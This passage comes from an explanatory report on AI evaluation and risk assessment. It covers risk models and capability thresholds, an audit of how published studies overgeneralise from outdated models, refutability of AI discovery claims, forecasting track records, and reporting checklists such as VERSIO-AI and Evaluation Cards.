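Another part of the code gives benchmarks more weight. Developers normally have to arrange for independent experts to evaluate a model, but they can claim an exemption if it is "similarly safe" to one that already complies. The evidence for this includes comparable benchmark results. But two models with the same scores may pose different risks if one has weaker safeguards or many more users.

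The code also asks developers to use "state of the art" methods of risk modelling. Jackson and colleagues point out that the code does not define these methods and that experts have not agreed on them. They compared two approaches after a workshop with 22 specialists.

The first builds scenarios much like the invoice fraud. Researchers start with data from before the use of AI to estimate how often people attempt an attack, how likely they are to complete it and how much harm it does. They then ask experts to estimate, as a range, how a model with certain benchmark scores would change each number. A computer draws thousands of combinations from these ranges and calculates the loss for each, which gives a range of likely yearly losses. In an application to cyberattacks, the researchers used two hacking benchmarks as inputs and estimated how AI would affect the number of attackers, the number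 of attacks each makes, the chance of success at each step and the harm done.

For example, the insurer might learn that a model scores 90% on a test of persuading people by phone. Its experts might judge that the chance of passing a company's phone check would rise from 0.1 to between 0.12 and 0.25. With 2,000 attempts a year, the expected loss would be between about $1.0 million and $2.2 million. The score is one piece of evidence, but the range comes from the experts' judgement about how the test relates to real companies.

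The second approach uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes in which the probability of each event depends on the events that influence it. Researchers use it to estimate how likely a threat is to cross a set limit, which could trigger an audit or a pause. The network can include defenders' safeguards as well as attackers' abilities.

Most current risk models treat their uncertain numbers as independent, which Jackson and colleagues consider rarely justified. Suppose a new language model has a 50% chance of doubling the thief's chances of passing the phone check, and a 50% chance of doubling his chances of moving the money. The probability that the fraud becomes four times as likely to succeed is 25% if the two improvements are independent, but 50% if the same underlying skill decides both. Modelling such links takes a lot of work, because five uncertain numbers form 10 pairs and ten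 form 45.

The results of AI risk models are also hard to check because the catastrophes they describe have not happened, whereas insurers can compare a flood model with records of floods. Researchers may leave out whole scenarios, which would make their totals too low. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure for the yearly loss.

The models can still help people compare safeguards. In the fraud example, a phone check that lets through a tenth as many thieves cuts the expected loss by 90%, whether thieves make 2,000 attempts or 20,000. Two teams that disagree widely about the total loss could therefore still agree on which safeguard to buy first.

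### Capability thresholds as early warnings

Many developers set a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they promise to act, without waiting for a full risk estimate. For instance, a developer might promise to strengthen its security before releasing any model that can give novices substantial help with a weapon.

Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, argues for such "if-then commitments" on practical grounds. A mature science of AI risk could take decades, he writes, and AI is advancing much faster than that. He compares early commitments to the first version of a software product, which a company releases with known faults and then improves. He therefore wants critics to focus less on whether a commitment is rigorously justified and more on whether the company keeps revising it and resolves the questions it left open.

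A threshold also lets a developer act before anyone is hurt, whereas a risk estimate based on past incidents may come too late. Testers can often check an ability in days or weeks. Although Barnett and Thiergart have doubts about evaluations, they agree that the results can give governments and companies a shared reason to act.

A capability threshold gives little information about how likely or how serious the harm would be. According to Jackson and colleagues, it therefore cannot show whether safeguards are strong enough for the danger. Terms such as "meaningful uplift" are also too vague to enforce consistently. California's SB 53 is more specific about harm because it defines catastrophic risk in terms of events that cause more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but a developer still has to work out which abilities could contribute to such an event.

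Barnett and Thiergart's main objection is that tests may not give developers enough warning of dangerous abilities. Developers often test for precursor abilities, which they expect to appear before the dangerous ones. These tests give no warning if both appear together, or if the dangerous ability does not depend on the precursor. Even if the precursor appears first, the dangerous ability may follow too soon for the warning to help.

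Suppose a developer tests its models every three months and needs two months to install new safeguards. If a precursor to a dangerous ability appears just after a test, the safeguards will be ready five months later. That is soon enough if the dangerous ability appears six months after the precursor. If development becomes twice as fast, the dangerous ability appears after three months, two months before the safeguards are ready.

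A developer can act on expected progress instead of waiting for a test result. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which applies whether the company observes such a speed-up or only expects one. In a securities filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met this threshold, basing that judgment on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

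Acting on a forecast gives a developer more time, but a forecast is harder for outsiders to check than a test result. Barnett and Thiergart note that nobody has yet built up a good record of forecasting AI capabilities. METR had access to internal data and interviewed Anthropic's staff, but Anthropic removed much of the evidence from the published report, partly to avoid helping others accelerate. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this makes METR's work harder to check.

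## How do limited findings become general claims about AI?

Most people who rely on an evaluation know its result only from an abstract, a news story or a policy briefing. These summaries may leave out the conditions under which the result holds.

Suppose the spreadsheet checker M has a cheaper version, M-mini. Researchers test M-mini with its reasoning switched off to save money, and they give it no way to run code. It finds 62 of 200 planted errors, or 31%.

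| Where the result appears | Wording | What has dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Methods section | "In March 2026, M-mini (version 2026-03-02), with reasoning off and no tools, found 62 of 200 planted errors in small-business workbooks." | nothing |
| Abstract | "Large language models find fewer than a third of the errors in spreadsheets." | the model, its settings, the date and the kind of error |
| Headline | "AI can't check your accounts" | the errors it did find, and the difference between failing and being unable |
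| Policy paper | "Since AI cannot audit accounts, the new rules need not cover it." | any sign that the claim comes from one test |

The most damaging change is in the abstract, because a journalist who reads only that cannot know that the researchers tested one cheap model. The policy paper could then leave accountants without rules for a tool that works. The same steps can also exaggerate a success. For example, "M found 180 of 200 planted errors" could become "AI outperforms auditors".

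### An audit of 18,574 papers

Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how far the models in published studies were behind the best ones available, and how often abstracts generalised from them. Their preregistered audit worked as follows:

1. They searched OpenAlex, a catalogue of research publications, for titles from January 2022 to April 2026 containing words such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". This gave 112,303 records.
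2. A language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the titles and abstracts. It kept 18,574 papers that tested a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming.
3. For each paper, they looked up the strongest model tested on the Epoch Capabilities Index. This index combines many benchmarks into one number, using item response theory, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 and GPT-5 has 150.
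4. They subtracted that model's number from the number of the best model publicly available on the date of the test.

For example, a paper that tested GPT-3.5 Turbo while GPT-4 was the best available model has a gap of 12.63 points.

They could calculate the gap for 12,668 papers, and the median was 10.45 points. The best models gained about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median gap equals roughly ten months of their progress. The gap also grew by about 4 points a year, because the models in the papers improved only about two thirds as fast as the best ones.

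The size of the gap is much less certain than its direction, because only 18.4% of the papers whose full text Gringras and Salahshoor could read gave a test date. For the others, they assumed the test took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. Assuming a longer delay shrinks the gap, because the best models were weaker at the earlier date.

| How the audit dated the tests | Median gap |
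|---|---|
| Undated tests on the day of publication | 14.84 points |
| Undated tests 180 days earlier (main analysis) | 10.45 points |
| Undated tests 365 days earlier | 3.83 points |
| Only the 746 papers with a stated date and a usable score | 3.52 points |

The last figure needs no assumption about dates, and it represents only about three months of progress. But researchers who report their test dates may choose models more carefully, so the figure may not apply to the other papers. The assumed 180 days may also be too short. The audit cannot show how much each explanation contributes.

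The main analysis also assumes that "ChatGPT" means GPT-3.5 Turbo when a paper gives no version. Guessing the version from the date instead lowers the median gap to about 9 points.

### From one model to "AI"

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of the abstracts state their conclusions about AI or language models in general. The odds of an abstract doing so rose by 23% a year, which would raise a share of 50% to about 55% in one year.

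DeepSeek labelled only about 42% of the abstracts this way. Compared with human labels on 231 papers, it missed roughly a quarter of the general claims, so the researchers adjusted the estimate upwards. Another language model, directed by one of the authors, had settled disagreements between the two human coders. Using only one coder's labels would give 50.2% or 58.6%, depending on the coder, so "about half" is a fair summary.

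A general claim can be justified. The audit counts "LLMs struggle with legal reasoning" as general whether the researchers tested one weak model or ten leading ones, although testing ten leading models would support the claim much better.

Readers often cannot find the missing details in the full paper either. Among papers that tested a model with a reasoning mode, 21.2% of the available full texts and only 2.2% of the abstracts stated whether that mode was on.

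Registration also makes the audit's own shortcomings visible. Gringras and Salahshoor replaced the language model they had planned to use for reading the papers, mainly because of cost. The two human coders' agreement about which model a paper mainly tested fell below the level the plan required. The researchers revised the coding rules but skipped the planned second round of human coding. They also skipped several planned robustness checks. Their title search found only about 60% of the relevant papers in the two subject areas where they checked for missing ones.

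### Distance from the best model is not error

A paper can be correct about the old model it tested, and its conclusion may also hold for newer models if they fail at the task too. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the studies with better models, so they cannot say how many conclusions would change.

They had expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones. The difference was −0.29 points, with a 95% interval from −0.79 to 0.20, so the audit does not support the idea that negative conclusions came from testing especially outdated models.

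The audit also covers only the first steps in the table about M-mini. It compares what researchers tested with what they wrote, but it does not trace how headlines or policy papers later report the results. How often qualifiers disappear after the abstract remains unmeasured.

To illustrate how weak test conditions might combine, Gringras and Salahshoor start with Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified. They multiply it by the share of performance that would remain after each of nine downgrades, such as no reasoning, a simpler scaffold and a plainer prompt. The result is 9.9%, about an eighth of the original score.

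This figure is sensitive to its assumptions. Only three of the nine steps use direct measurements on the benchmark, and all three change the model as well as the setting. The scaffold step, for instance, lowers the score from 63.7% to 33.6% but also replaces Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The step for losing tools compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o in the same scaffold, without removing any tools. Leaving that step out raises the final score to about 14%. If half the drop in the scaffold step came from the older model, correcting for that as well would raise the final score to about 21%.

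Multiplication also assumes that each downgrade lowers performance by the same proportion whatever else has changed. Suppose M finds 80% of errors with reasoning, with code or with both, but only 40% with neither. Removing just one has no effect, so multiplying the separate effects predicts 80% when both are gone, twice the true figure. In other cases the product is too low, because two downgrades take away the same help and multiplying counts that loss twice.

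Gringras and Salahshoor present the calculation as an illustration and do not apply it to any paper. A more direct measure is the share of papers that had a gap of at least 12 points, a bare or poorly described setup, and a general claim with no human comparison. This share was 8.9% in the fields where Gringras and Salahshoor expected a human comparison. It rises to 36.8% if the last condition requires only a general claim or a missing comparison, rather than both.

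### Can anyone refute a claim of discovery?

Reports that AI has made a scientific discovery can also claim more than their evidence supports. Mossel (2026), in *The Refutability Gap*, argues that many such reports are not scientific claims at all, because nobody outside the company could show them to be false. He gives four reasons:

- **Novelty.** The discovery may already be somewhere in the training data, perhaps in another language, and outsiders cannot search that data.
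- **Changing models.** The company may update the model before anyone repeats the experiment.
- **Missing transcripts.** Without the full conversation, readers cannot tell which ideas came from the scientists who wrote the prompts.
- **Missing failures.** A report of one success leaves out the failed attempts, and what the same people could have achieved without AI.

Mossel wrote in January 2026 that developers should publish the training method, the training data with a search tool, the model and the complete transcript. Todd (2026) writes in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that AI had solved hundreds of important open problems in mathematics by October.

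Some of that year's AI-generated proofs are in a form that can be verified by a proof checker, a program that tests every step against fixed logical rules. A proof that passes is correct, whatever the model had read and however many attempts it needed. Nobody has to run the model again, so updates to it don't matter. Establishing that these theorems are true therefore does not require the public models and training data that Mossel demands.

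The proofs also resolve much of his worry about novelty. When specialists have worked on a famous problem for decades without success, the training data is unlikely to have contained a solution that nobody noticed. An unnoticed solution is more plausible for an obscure problem, because few people would have recognised it.

Mossel's other two points still hold. A checked proof does not show how much a mathematician contributed through the prompts, or whether the model succeeded once in two attempts or once in 10,000. It is therefore much better evidence that the system produced a correct proof than that AI makes mathematicians ten times as productive. Mossel also objects to claims that models reason as people do, which a proof checker cannot test.

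### One task and a whole profession

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton predicted that computers would read medical scans better than radiologists within five years, and that the profession would disappear. Townhall's *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (2026) reports that this has not happened and quotes his explanation from a June 2026 interview.

Hinton gave two reasons for his mistake. When AI makes it cheaper to read a scan, hospitals can order more scans, so they may not need fewer radiologists. He had also based his picture of the whole profession on one former student, who read scans all day and never talked to people. Hinton still thinks AI is taking over that kind of work, and says there are about a hundred federally approved systems for interpreting scans.

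His prediction combined a claim about a task, reading scans, with a claim about a whole job. Even perfect accuracy on scans would not have supported the claim about the job without evidence about demand and the rest of a radiologist's work.

Townhall, an opinionated outlet, also generalises when it treats Hinton's error as a reason to distrust people who call for sweeping regulation of AI. One failed forecast about employment is a good reason to question similar forecasts, but weak evidence about whether AI needs regulation.

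### Confident doubts that aged badly

Forecasts of slow progress have also been wrong. Todd compared predictions with 18 months of results and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress. The public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it most. AI researchers did somewhat better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

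| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on the programming test LiveCodeBench Pro by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters: $90 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
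| Over 1,000 AI researchers, median: AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | apparently September 2026, and hundreds of other important open problems by October |

Todd had put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, predicted rapid progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy".

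Part of Todd's explanation is that people misread low scores. Progress was fairly steady on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise as only two points will expect just a few more points over the next years. The 2% may be accurate, but it does not show that AI will be unable to do the task for decades.

Todd's conclusion may not hold as a general rule. He wrote in October 2026, and many of the forecasts were for the end of that year. If AI has already passed a forecast, we know the forecast was too low, but we can't know that one was too high until its deadline. Todd's own median forecast of $225 billion in revenue, for example, may still prove too high. The underestimates are also probably not independent, because in early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would continue.

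Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecasts for that year were close on most benchmarks. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The main exception was Cybench, a computer security benchmark, where the median forecast was 20 points too low. Most forecasters were also right that AI would not have large effects on economic output or employment by 2026.

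### Two ways to keep the conditions attached

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a reporting checklist called VERSIO-AI. It has 13 items, including the exact model version, test date, tools, scaffold, prompts and number of runs. They want journals to reject a paper without review if it lacks any of three:

- the model's exact identifier;
- the kind of capability claim, such as whether it concerns the best models available or only cheap ones;
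- whether reasoning was on, if the model has that option.

The M-mini researchers could meet all three requirements in two sentences: "We tested M-mini, version 2026-03-02, with reasoning off. Our conclusions concern low-cost models without tools." Testing the best model can be much harder, since a leading reasoning model may cost 10 to 100 times as much per token as a cheaper one. Gringras and Salahshoor therefore want research funders to require disclosure and also pay for access to leading models.

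Their list of three omits the test date, although the separate specification for VERSIO-AI makes the date and the model version the grounds for rejection. They have not yet reconciled the two rules. The audit's median gap is so uncertain because test dates are missing, which is a good reason to include the date.

There is little evidence yet that the VERSIO-AI checklist changes what researchers report. Gringras and Salahshoor list six papers that meet the requirements relevant to their own claims. All six came out before the checklist, so they show that researchers can report this information, but not that the checklist leads them to do so. A repeat of the audit, planned for 2028, could show whether reporting has improved, but could not by itself show that the checklist was the reason.

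*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that collects published results automatically instead of asking researchers to fill in another form. It covers 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and about 102,000 results. The system is unrelated to Jo and Wilson's "Evaluation Card".

The cards give each result an address with up to five levels: the benchmark family, any larger collection it belongs to, the benchmark itself, the part of the benchmark and the scoring rule. A reader who sees that GPT-5 scored 99.4% on "MATH" can learn from the address that this is its accuracy on the advanced part of a version called MATH-500. The cards also flag missing settings, incomplete documentation, results that come only from a model's developer, and scores that may not be comparable.

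Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature, prompt template or reasoning mode. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party reported a result. Where several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than 5% in 51.9% of cases.

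An empty field may mean only that the software did not find the information, since some details appear in documents it does not read. Still, the system already operates at a scale that would be hard to reach with a voluntary form, but that is not evidence that journalists or officials who use it draw better conclusions. A trial could test whether they do by giving some of them the cards and others only the headline scores, then asking them what each result supports.

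### Four claims rewritten

Researchers can make a headline writer less likely to drop a qualifier by putting the important conditions in the same sentence as the result, but neither remedy can prevent it. The third example below assumes a developer has published a checked proof without the prompts or failed attempts.

| Overclaim | Claim that the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| "AI can't check your accounts." | "In March 2026, M-mini found 31% of 200 planted errors in small-business workbooks, with reasoning off and no tools." |
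| "Most studies of AI are wrong." | "In an audit of 12,668 papers, the median paper tested a model about 10 index points behind the best available, mostly using assumed test dates. In the 746 papers with stated dates, the gap was 3.5 points. The audit did not check whether the conclusions were right." |
| "AI makes mathematical discoveries without human help." | "This AI system produced a proof of the theorem, and a proof checker accepted it. The developer has not disclosed how much people helped or how many attempts failed." |
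| "Experts always underestimate AI." | "By October 2026, AI had passed several forecasts for the end of that year. Most median forecasts for 2025 benchmarks were close, and forecasters were right to expect little effect on employment by 2026." |

The first rewritten claim is too long for a headline, but "Cheap AI model misses most planted spreadsheet errors" would fit.
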